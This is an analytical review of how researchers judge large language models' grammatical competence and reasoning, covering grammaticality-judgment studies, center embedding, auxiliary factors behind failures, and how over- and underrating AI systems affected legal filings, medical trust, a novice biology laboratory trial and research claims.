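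Dentella and colleagues argue that people sometimes misjudge sentences because of tiredness, distraction or limited memory, but that these do not affect LLMs, so a model that has learned a rule should apply it every time. They conclude that inaccurate or unstable judgments are a reason to doubt that LLMs have humanlike competence in language.

This conclusion assumes that a model which knows the grammar can also answer questions about it. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) challenge that assumption in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. To judge whether a sentence is "grammatically correct", a model has to know what the term means and apply it to the sentence, which writing correctly does not require. The researchers paired each of the 80 original sentences with one that differed only in the feature being tested, then compared the probabilities of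 the two sentences.

The models now did perfectly or almost perfectly on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. In "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died," for example, the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. People got 47.1% of the center-embedded sentences right, no better than chance. Across all the sentences, people were also more likely to accept a sentence when its surprisal (how improbable it was under the model) was lower than its partner's. The correlations were −0.74 and −0.67 for the two davinci models.

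Hu and colleagues then repeated the original question with the instruction given to people, which allowed only two answers. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still performed near chance, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people. The davinci models therefore gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences but couldn't reliably identify them when asked. Their answers alone would have suggested that they lacked the grammatical knowledge reflected in their probabilities.

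Other evidence suggests that the bias towards "yes" has little to do with grammar. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* reports that many models leaned towards "yes" or "maybe" on medical questions, though newer models did so less. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) concludes that Dentella and colleagues' negative results need strong qualification.

Hu and colleagues' method has limits too. Choosing the better of two sentences is easier than judging one alone, and a person who accepts or rejects a single sentence has no matching sentence to compare it with. The scores above the human level also need care. Hu and colleagues themselves show that the original labels are questionable. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had marked as wrong. A model that rejects such a sentence gains a point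 for agreeing with the label but is not necessarily better at English. (Mahowald and another of the paper's five authors also led the review that proposed separating formal from functional competence, so they had a position to defend, but they released their data and code.)

Dentella and colleagues found a real difference between the models of 2023 and people, who can usually say whether an ordinary sentence is correct and give the same answer when asked again. This difference matters to anyone who wants to use an LLM as a theory of human language, but it is weak evidence about whether the models knew English grammar.

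The form of the request also matters. In *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople*, Qiu, Duan and Cai (2024) tested ChatGPT on 148 linguistic phenomena by having it rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale, and choose the better sentence of a pair. They attribute their results partly to the nature of these tasks. Hu and Frank asked models questions about pairs of sentences and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the same sentences. The probabilities often gave better results across several datasets and model sizes.

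Models have since improved at explicit analysis of language. In 2025 Gašper Beguš, Maksymilian Dąbkowski and Ryan Rhodes reported tests in which LLMs had to draw syntactic trees, which are diagrams of how the phrases in a sentence fit together, and work out rules about sounds. OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did far better than the other models. The researchers suggest that this written reasoning may be why. If so, better reasoning improved the model's analysis of language, which would fit the view that earlier models failed at such tasks for reasons other than poor grammar.

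### Nested sentences and fair comparisons

Millière and Rathkopf describe a second dispute, over center embedding. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in nested clauses. This looked like direct evidence of a grammatical weakness, rather than an inference from poor reasoning.

Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had been given only the test sentences. When he gave LLMs a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. So few examples probably clarified the task rather than teaching the models to handle nested clauses.

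Some linguists reply to results like this by arguing that an LLM's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge of grammar, because extra time does not help it. People who misread a nested sentence often get it right after more time or a second look, so these linguists conclude that they must have known the grammar and run short of memory. In 2023, GPT-3.5 failed to work out who did what in "The mouse that the cat that the dog painted taught sang". When told to think longer, it repeated that nobody could tell.

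That was a fair description of one conversation, but it does not hold for LLMs in general. Telling GPT-3.5 to think longer did not make it work through the sentence. Developers have since trained models to reason at length in writing before they answer, and many of these models do better when allowed to write more.

### Performance, competence and auxiliary factors

The disputes over judgments and nested sentences both depend on the difference between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behavior matches the standard for success on a task, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material can panic and perform badly. When psychologists study people, they allow for both possibilities. Millière and Rathkopf observe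 that researchers studying LLMs mostly allow for only the first, warning that a success may not show competence but treating a failure as evidence that competence is missing.

They call the habit of always taking failure as proof that an ability is missing *auxiliary oversight*, because it overlooks auxiliary factors, causes of failure that are separate from the ability being tested. They describe three kinds in LLMs:

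- **Task demands.** The test requires something besides the ability in question, such as talking about grammar in a test of grammar.
- **Limits on computation.** The model has too little room to work out the answer. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing many times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars "but had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored "glow sticks", which is correct.
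- **Interference.** The model contains a mechanism that would give the right answer, but another mechanism gets in its way. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that was learning modular addition, the kind used with clocks, where 9 + 5 is 2. The network developed a general method while it still held memorized answers, and its scores on new problems stayed low until training removed them.

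A defender of LLMs could blame any failure on auxiliary factors and insist that the model has the ability. Millière and Rathkopf offer two conditions that limit this. The factor must lower performance, which researchers can check by removing it, and it must be independent of the ability in question. Hu and Frank's result meets both conditions, since performance often improved when they stopped asking for verdicts, and people can speak a language without being able to discuss its grammar. Millière and Rathkopf also want researchers to examine a model's internal mechanisms where possible. If no change in conditions produces a success, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the ability.

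The second bias they describe, *mechanistic chauvinism*, is the assumption that an LLM lacks real competence if it reaches the right answers by a different process from the one people use. They compare two imaginary systems that add numbers. One looks up memorized sums and fails on any sum not in its table. The other has learned a general method that no person uses, and it can add numbers it has never seen. They consider the second system competent at addition because its method is general.

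In grammar, this means that a model that makes verbs agree correctly in new sentences has learned agreement, whatever its internal method. Chomsky's description of ChatGPT as a "lumbering statistical engine", even if accurate, would not show that it hasn't. But the method matters a great deal for explaining how people use language, and a model's success does not explain that any more than a drone's flight explains how birds fly. Critics who say that LLMs do not explain human language are therefore not committing mechanistic chauvinism, as long as they don't also conclude that LLMs have not mastered it.

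Borchmann goes too far in the other direction. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak in defining language as everything that people say and write, and he takes LLMs' ability to produce it as support for Mańczak's theory that frequency of use governs language. He argues well that the demand to explain the rules of syntax comes from one contestable theory of language. But if language is just text, a system that produces convincing text has mastered language almost by definition. That makes the question of mastery trivial, and the definition gives no reason to run tests such as minimal pairs, which could show that a model has not mastered some part of the grammar.

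### When a failed reasoning test does not show poor reasoning

The mirror-image error starts from the claim that a system reasons badly, but the evidence for that claim may also have causes other than poor reasoning. Letter puzzles are a well-studied example. If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that LLMs matched or beat the average person on new analogy problems, including letter puzzles.

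Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried puzzles with a rearranged alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins M, A, F, X, Q, T, B, K. If MAF changes to MAQ, then XQT should change to XQK, because Q comes two places after F and K comes two places after T. The analogy is the same as before, but the LLMs did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy and had depended on the familiar alphabet.

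Webb and his colleagues replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which LLMs did badly unless they could run a program to do it. On this view, a model might correctly identify that the last letter moves two places and still give the wrong letter. Millière and Rathkopf find the reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but this is easier for them because they can look back at the printed alphabet.

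If the claim being tested is that LLMs can recognize an analogy, difficulty with counting is a separate problem. But if the claim is that they can solve unfamiliar problems reliably, as Lewis and Mitchell expected of a general reasoner, they need to be able to count, so the failure is evidence against it. In either case, the failure isn't evidence of poor command of English. A critic who inferred poor reasoning from the failed puzzle, and then poor command of language from poor reasoning, would be making two doubtful inferences.

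Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" does not show poor command of language either. An LLM receives the word as one or more tokens rather than as separate letters, so the letters it has to count are not directly in its input. A person who has only heard a word may also not know how many r's are in it.

### When a failure does bear on language

Some reasoning errors do show poor command of language. The meaning of words such as *not*, *every*, *few* and *unless* lies mainly in the inferences they allow, so a person who gets those inferences wrong does not know the words. Someone who hears "Few of the guests stayed" and concludes that most of them stayed has misunderstood *few*, even if they can pronounce it and place it correctly in a sentence. If an LLM persistently made this mistake, a critic would be right to cite it as evidence of a gap in the model's English.

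"John is too stubborn to talk to" is also a good test of command of English, because knowing the language includes knowing who is not talking to whom. Chomsky and colleagues chose this test but predicted the result instead of running it. A rule about joined clauses provides another test. English allows "the neighbor that Ann met and that Tom will write to", but not "the neighbor that Ann met and that Tom will write to his sister", because the neighbor has no place in the second clause. Given a longer pair of this kind in 2023, ChatGPT chose the wrong version and described it as clearer. Four language models tested earlier had all failed on this rule. A critic who cites these results is using evidence about grammar, and so has not made the mirror-image error, even if later models follow the rule.

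A model might read that at most three of ten boxes are empty and wrongly deny that at least seven contain something. To test whether such an error comes from language or reasoning, researchers can change either the language or the reasoning a task requires and keep the other the same.

| Further test | Result | Likely source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same problem in symbols (*e* ≤ 3, with 10 boxes in all) | The model succeeds | The meaning of "at most" |
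| Ask only whether four empty boxes would fit the statement | The model says yes | The meaning of "at most" |
| Give the problem in symbols and in simpler words | The model fails at both | Reasoning or arithmetic |
| Let the model write out its working | The model succeeds | Too little room to work out the answer |
| Translate the problem into another language | The model succeeds | Command of the first language, or the wording |

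Researchers need many examples of each kind, because a model may get any one right or wrong by chance.

*Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compares three chatbots on the same problems in English, Hebrew and Russian. One problem was a version of the Wason selection task, in which a person chooses which cards to turn over to check an if-then rule. ChatGPT was right 87.9% of the time in Hebrew and 84.5% in English, but only 45.3% in Russian. The logic was the same in all three languages, so an inability to reason about if-then rules cannot explain the difference.

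A general weakness in Russian does not explain ChatGPT's trouble with the Russian selection task, because on a problem about word frequency it did best in Russian, with about 94%, and worst in English, with 58.6%. The wording of a particular translation may have caused the trouble, or ChatGPT may have seen some versions of the problems in its training text. Claude and Gemini were nearly perfect on the selection task in all three languages, so the Russian version was possible to follow.

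Languages with little written text give the strongest reason to connect poor answers with poor command of language. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) remark that LLMs "talk just like we do", which is a reasonable summary for English. Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that this holds for all languages, because LLMs need large amounts of text and their design may favor English and other European languages. They are especially cautious about signed languages and languages structured very differently from English, though they also see growing evidence of good performance in a variety of languages.

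Many readers have seen an LLM write hundreds of correct sentences in English, but few have seen it do so in a language with few books and websites. If the model fails a puzzle in such a language, the failure is therefore a real sign that it may not have understood the question. Minimal pairs in that language would be a better test, but a native speaker may have to write them first.

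## Effects on capability claims and risk assessments

People decide how to use an AI system, and how much to worry about it, partly based on what they think it can do. When they misjudge it, the effect on risk depends on how they act on that judgment. A lawyer who overrates a chatbot may file its work without checking it, while an official who overrates it may treat it as a greater threat than it is. Underrating a system can protect people from its bad answers but also leave institutions unprepared for what it can do.

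| Misjudgement | Possible result | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating | Careless reliance | Invented citations in court filings, trust in poor medical answers |
| Overrating | Exaggerated fear | Forecasts of how much LLMs would help novices in a biology laboratory |
| Underrating | Protection from bad advice | Radiologists who resisted a program's wrong suggestions |
| Underrating | Lack of preparation | Researchers who cited the failures of old models as current |

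The fluency error and the mirror error can both cause misjudgements of capability and risk, but so can lack of money, time pressure, outdated evidence and poor tests.

### Invented citations in court filings

LLMs sometimes invent court decisions and cite them in the usual legal format. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database maintained by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists ten invented decisions in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT. The database contained about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

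Charlotin mostly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and does not try to count every fake citation. The total can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained unnoticed mistakes or no mistakes.

The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the fall, and that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. The fall may be smaller than it looks, though. The quarterly figures and the 712 earlier cases add up to only 2,102, so more than 200 older cases were probably added to the database late, and the figures for the latest quarters may also rise as late cases are added. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports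 a separate Canadian count that was still rising, from 104 decisions in 2025 to 146 from January to September 2026.

Some lawyers clearly trusted their chatbots. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it because he believed it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

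Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which trust is a less convincing explanation. Of the 60 cases cited in one brief, 14 did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he kept filing invented cases after the court warned him. The judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client.

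In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing clients before it. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that some of the decisions she cited did not exist and that others contradicted her argument. The court said that even a cursory search of its database would have exposed many of the errors.

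The fluency error may have contributed to these cases. When a human colleague writes a competent brief, the decisions it cites nearly always exist, and a lawyer may expect the same of a chatbot that writes equally well. Charlotin told AFP that legal citations are easy for an AI system to imitate because they follow a fixed format, and that no lawyer knows every past case. This explains why a fake citation looks real, but lawyers have a duty to check citations however convincing they look, so their failure also reflects carelessness, time pressure or, in the New York case, a refusal to check.

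Many of the people in these cases have no lawyer. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers among the database's 1,492 American cases. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes on his technology blog, points out that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap AI tools. People without a lawyer may use a chatbot without believing that it reasons well, because the alternative is no help.

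These filings also make it harder for judges to treat good writing as a sign of care. According to Droit-inc, the chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec said in August that filings from people without lawyers had become better written but contained more fictitious references. Courts now have to check those references one by one.

### Trust in medical answers

Court records show people's mistakes, but not what they were thinking when they made them. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied trust more directly, using three experiments with 300 participants. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health service and had GPT-3 answer the same kinds of question. Four physicians graded the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. In one experiment, participants each rated ten answers without knowing who had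 written them.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 | 3.97 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The small differences in their favor were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in willingness to follow the advice.

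Shekar and colleagues argue that the style of the answers cannot explain the ratings, because the three groups did not differ significantly in length, emotional tone or a standard readability score. But that score depends on the length of words and sentences, not on spelling or grammar. One doctor's reply about taping an athlete's fingers contained several misspellings and ran its sentences together, while GPT-3's answer to the same question was clean and easy to follow. Participants also said they understood GPT-3's answers better. Fluency may have helped GPT-3, but the answers also differed in content, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

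Some of the answers labeled low-accuracy may also have been doubtful rather than wrong, since an answer received that label if most of the physicians' grades were "maybe" or worse. These physicians seem to have known that an AI system had written the answers. When six other physicians graded answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. Participants who trusted GPT-3 as much as a doctor may therefore have been less mistaken than the study's title suggests.

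Chatbots newer than GPT-3 have also given bad medical advice. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians reviewed 888 answers from four chatbots. The share of answers with problems ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share judged unsafe ranged from 5% to 13%. These figures indicate the risk to patients who follow every answer, but the study did not measure how many patients do.

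People also rely too much on machines that produce no prose. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. A supposed AI program suggested a category for each on a standard scale of how suspicious the image looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the program's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

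The program gave only a category, so fluent language cannot have misled its users. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports no study that tested this directly. Some of the trust people place in chatbots may therefore be trust they would place in any machine that had usually been right.

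### Expected and actual help in a biology laboratory

LLMs do well on written biology tests, which has led researchers and governments to worry that they could help untrained people produce dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this concern in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one common in gene therapy research.

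The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the results were known, a companion study asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) what would happen.

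| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual completion rate | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected LLMs to raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, but the rate was slightly lower with LLMs than without them. This is a documented case of experts overestimating how much AI would help novices. The result is much weaker evidence that LLMs make no difference, because only nine people completed the sequence.

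Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio, the completion rate with LLMs divided by the rate without them, of 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with LLMs cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The forecasters expected rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without, and the ratio of those rates, 2.25, falls within the interval. Their expected gain of 15 percentage points fits the result less well, because a rough calculation from the counts puts the true difference between −9 and +6 points. The forecasters were therefore wrong about how many novices would succeed, with or without LLMs, but the trial does not rule out their belief that LLMs would more than double the rate.

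Other measures suggest that LLMs helped somewhat. In the group with LLMs, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = .059). That group also had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that combined the tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparison.

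The forecasters had better evidence than fluency, since LLMs had outscored experts on written biology tests, so fluent language is not the most likely reason for their mistake. But those tests did not measure whether a beginner could do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that experts wrote the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. The forecasters may also have judged what is hard for AI by what is hard for humans, and assumed that a system that answers experts' questions can easily guide a beginner. Forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of all kinds of treatments in social science experiments, so part of their error may have had nothing to do with AI.

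Between the second week and the eighth, participants with LLMs came to think the LLMs less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. LLMs often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, perhaps because videos show how to handle the equipment.

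Software developers have made a similar misjudgement. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organization METR in which experienced developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. The tools made them 19% slower, but afterwards the developers still believed they had saved time. Like the laboratory forecast, theirs was about how much AI would help people, so neither result shows that experts overestimate what AI systems can do alone.

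### When underrating a system protects people

The program in the mammogram experiment was right about 28 of the last 40 images, so a radiologist who dismissed it as useless would have underrated it. But its 12 wrong suggestions could not have misled that radiologist. When the program was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the experiment still chose the correct category 45.5% of the time, more than twice as often as the least experienced. They may have trusted the program less, or they may have been better at reading mammograms.

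Distrust also makes people reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with an LLM and some without. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. Physicians with access to the LLM may have distrusted its good answers, or may not have known how to get them. Nothing suggests that they doubted its command of language, so the trial shows no sign of the mirror error.

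General suspicion does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI system, or a doctor with AI assistance. Participants trusted GPT-3's high-accuracy answers less when they thought an AI system had written them than when they thought a doctor had. The label did not significantly change their trust in the low-accuracy answers, where more suspicion would have been useful.

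### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that AI researchers often describe the best systems as much less capable than they are. He calls this underclaiming and thinks it is partly a well-meant reaction to hype. His examples from research on language involve three kinds of mistake.

Researchers sometimes present the failures of old or weak models as if they applied to current ones. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that a program could fool reading-comprehension systems by adding a misleading sentence to each passage. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on ordinary passages and 39 on the altered ones. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 89 on ordinary passages and 69 on altered ones. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems" in general.

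Slow research makes this mistake more likely. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference and found that none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Five covered only BERT, which was by then nearly three years old. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Someone who reads the latest papers on what models can do and on where they fail may therefore be reading about two different generations of models.

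Readers of the laboratory trial could make the same mistake. Its participants used models from the summer of 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced systems could do. Someone who cites the trial in late 2026 as proof that AI cannot help novices is relying on evidence about models more than a year old, and the results did not justify that conclusion even for those models.

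A second mistake is to treat claims about "understanding" as claims about behavior. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system which learns only from the form of language "cannot in principle" learn its meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and something outside it. Bowman accepts their argument under that definition. But he points out that a translation program that learned everything from text could have a detailed internal model of the world, use it to translate very well, and still lack meaning in this sense. The argument therefore can't be used to predict how well a system will translate, summarize or answer questions.

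Some researchers cited Bender and Koller's paper for more than it showed. One paper used it to support the claim that models had succeeded by exploiting patterns in the test data rather than by understanding language better. Another cited it as proof that models cannot learn meaning from form alone, then proposed a new training method that also used only form. If Bender and Koller are right, no such method could solve the problem, so the second paper treated a limit in principle as something engineers could fix.

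The third mistake concerns adversarial tests, which researchers build by collecting examples that a particular model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 9,800 of 10,000 questions correctly and researchers make a test from the 200 it missed. That model will score 0% on the test. A second model that makes half of the same mistakes and no others will score 50%, although it answers 99% of all the questions correctly. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but a low score does not show how often a model fails in general. Even a careful person could score 0% on a test made up of questions on which their judgment differed from the majority's.

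Bowman quotes a paper that used results from an adversarial test to claim that language models ignore negation. This is close to the mirror error when the test examples also require reasoning, because a model may know what "not" means and fail for another reason. In most of his examples, though, the researchers relied on old evidence, changed the meaning of a word, or misread a score, rather than inferring poor language from poor reasoning. Incentives may also contribute, since a negative claim can look modest and reviewers may examine it less closely than a boast.

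Bowman gives two reasons why underclaiming is dangerous. The first is that it can make researchers lose credibility. Suppose a company finds that a language model sorts job applications well enough for its purposes. Researchers who want to protect applicants tell the company that the model does not understand language. The company can see that the model is useful, so it stops listening to them, including when they warn that the model is biased against some applicants. That warning may be correct, and those applicants will suffer if the company ignores it.

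The second reason is that governments and researchers cannot prepare for more capable systems if they do not know how capable the current ones are. Bowman expected better language systems to disrupt education, medicine and law, and to make mass surveillance and misinformation more effective. He also took seriously the possibility that highly capable AI could cause a catastrophe. He added that an accurate account of current capabilities is just as necessary if these fears are mistaken, because it could redirect money and prevent needless regulation.

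Bowman's examples show that underclaiming happened, but not how common it was. He chose most of them by looking for misleading citations, and his sample of conference papers was small. Later progress in mathematics supports his point about preparation, since an institution that had planned around GPT-3's failures at three-digit addition would have been badly wrong about the systems of 2026.

### Whether hype does more harm

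Critics of the AI industry can reply that hype is the greater danger, because companies have far larger audiences than researchers and profit when people overrate their products. Bowman concedes that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the media, and that it can encourage reckless use of AI where mistakes cause serious harm. He cites a 2018 paper that claimed a translation system had reached human parity, a claim that later researchers found to be severely exaggerated.

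Qi and Wang give a theoretical reason to worry more about overrating. In their mathematical model, a worker with limited time uses AI on a series of projects. The worker can spend more time on each project, making it more likely to succeed, or spend less time on each and complete more of them. An invented example shows what can happen when a worker with 40 hours gets a better AI system.

| AI system and worker's opinion of it | Hours per project | Projects | Success rate | Successful projects |
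|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, judged accurately | 4 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| New system, judged accurately | 2 | 20 | 75% | 15 |
| New system, overrated | 1 | 40 | 15% | 6 |
| New system, underrated | 4 | 10 | 90% | 9 |

A worker who overrates the new system checks too little and has fewer successes than before, while one who underrates it still gains, but much less than they could. Qi and Wang show that this asymmetry can occur but not that it is typical. In their model, overrating a better system makes workers do worse than before only over a certain range.

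The argument that hype is worse is strong for lawyers, doctors and others who rely on AI at work. The overconfident worker in the example also produces 34 failures, and a failed legal brief or diagnosis can hurt a client or patient. But Qi and Wang's model covers only a firm's output and profit. It leaves out the harm Bowman has in mind, which is to institutions that don't plan for a system because they don't expect it to work. Nobody has measured both kinds of harm on the same scale, so the claim that hype is worse overall remains a judgment.

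Even if hype does more harm, that is no reason for researchers to exaggerate the weaknesses of AI systems. A lawyer who reads an accurate report that a chatbot invents citations has a reason to check them. The claim that it "doesn't understand language" is too vague to warn the lawyer of this, and may seem absurd after the chatbot has drafted a good letter.

### What an assessor should record

Bowman proposes that anyone who reports that a model has failed a test should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, similarly recommend describing AI systems by the particular capacities they have demonstrated. An assessor can follow both recommendations by recording these details about the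 model and the test, along with the capacities the model demonstrated, instead of a general verdict such as "it reasons like an expert" or "it doesn't understand".

| What to record | Entry for the laboratory trial |
|---|---|
| Task | Complete three laboratory tasks that model the production of a virus |
| Conditions | Novices with internet access and four hours of training in using LLMs, working for eight weeks without human guidance |
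| Model version | Leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, June to August 2025, with safety classifiers off |
| Reasoning budget | No single setting; participants chose their models and used from almost no tokens to 1.4 million each |
| Verified outcome | 4 of 77 succeeded with LLMs and 5 of 76 without; the people who assessed the results did not know who had used LLMs |

The task should be specific enough for someone else to repeat it. "Biology" is too broad, because it covers both the written tests on which LLMs beat experts and the laboratory work in which they gave novices little measurable help. The conditions should include whether the system worked alone or with a person, since the physicians' trial gave very different results for the two. They should also include any auxiliary factor that could cause a failure, such as instructions that the model might misread.

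A model's reasoning budget is the time, text or money it may use before it answers. A system that fails to settle a conjecture within the $300 that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed might succeed with $3,000. That success would not show what an ordinary user will get for a few cents.

Verifying an outcome requires a check that does not depend on how convincing the answer looks. The New York lawyer had AI review his brief three times, but looking up all 60 cases would have exposed the 14 that were invented. For work without a single right answer, such as medical advice, the assessor can have several experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and report how often the experts disagree.

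Stating the model version is even more important when reporting a failure than when reporting a success because, as Bowman observes, developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next version and remove its failures. An official who wants to know whether the models of late 2026 can help a novice in the laboratory will see from the entry above that the trial tested older models, and that a new trial is needed.
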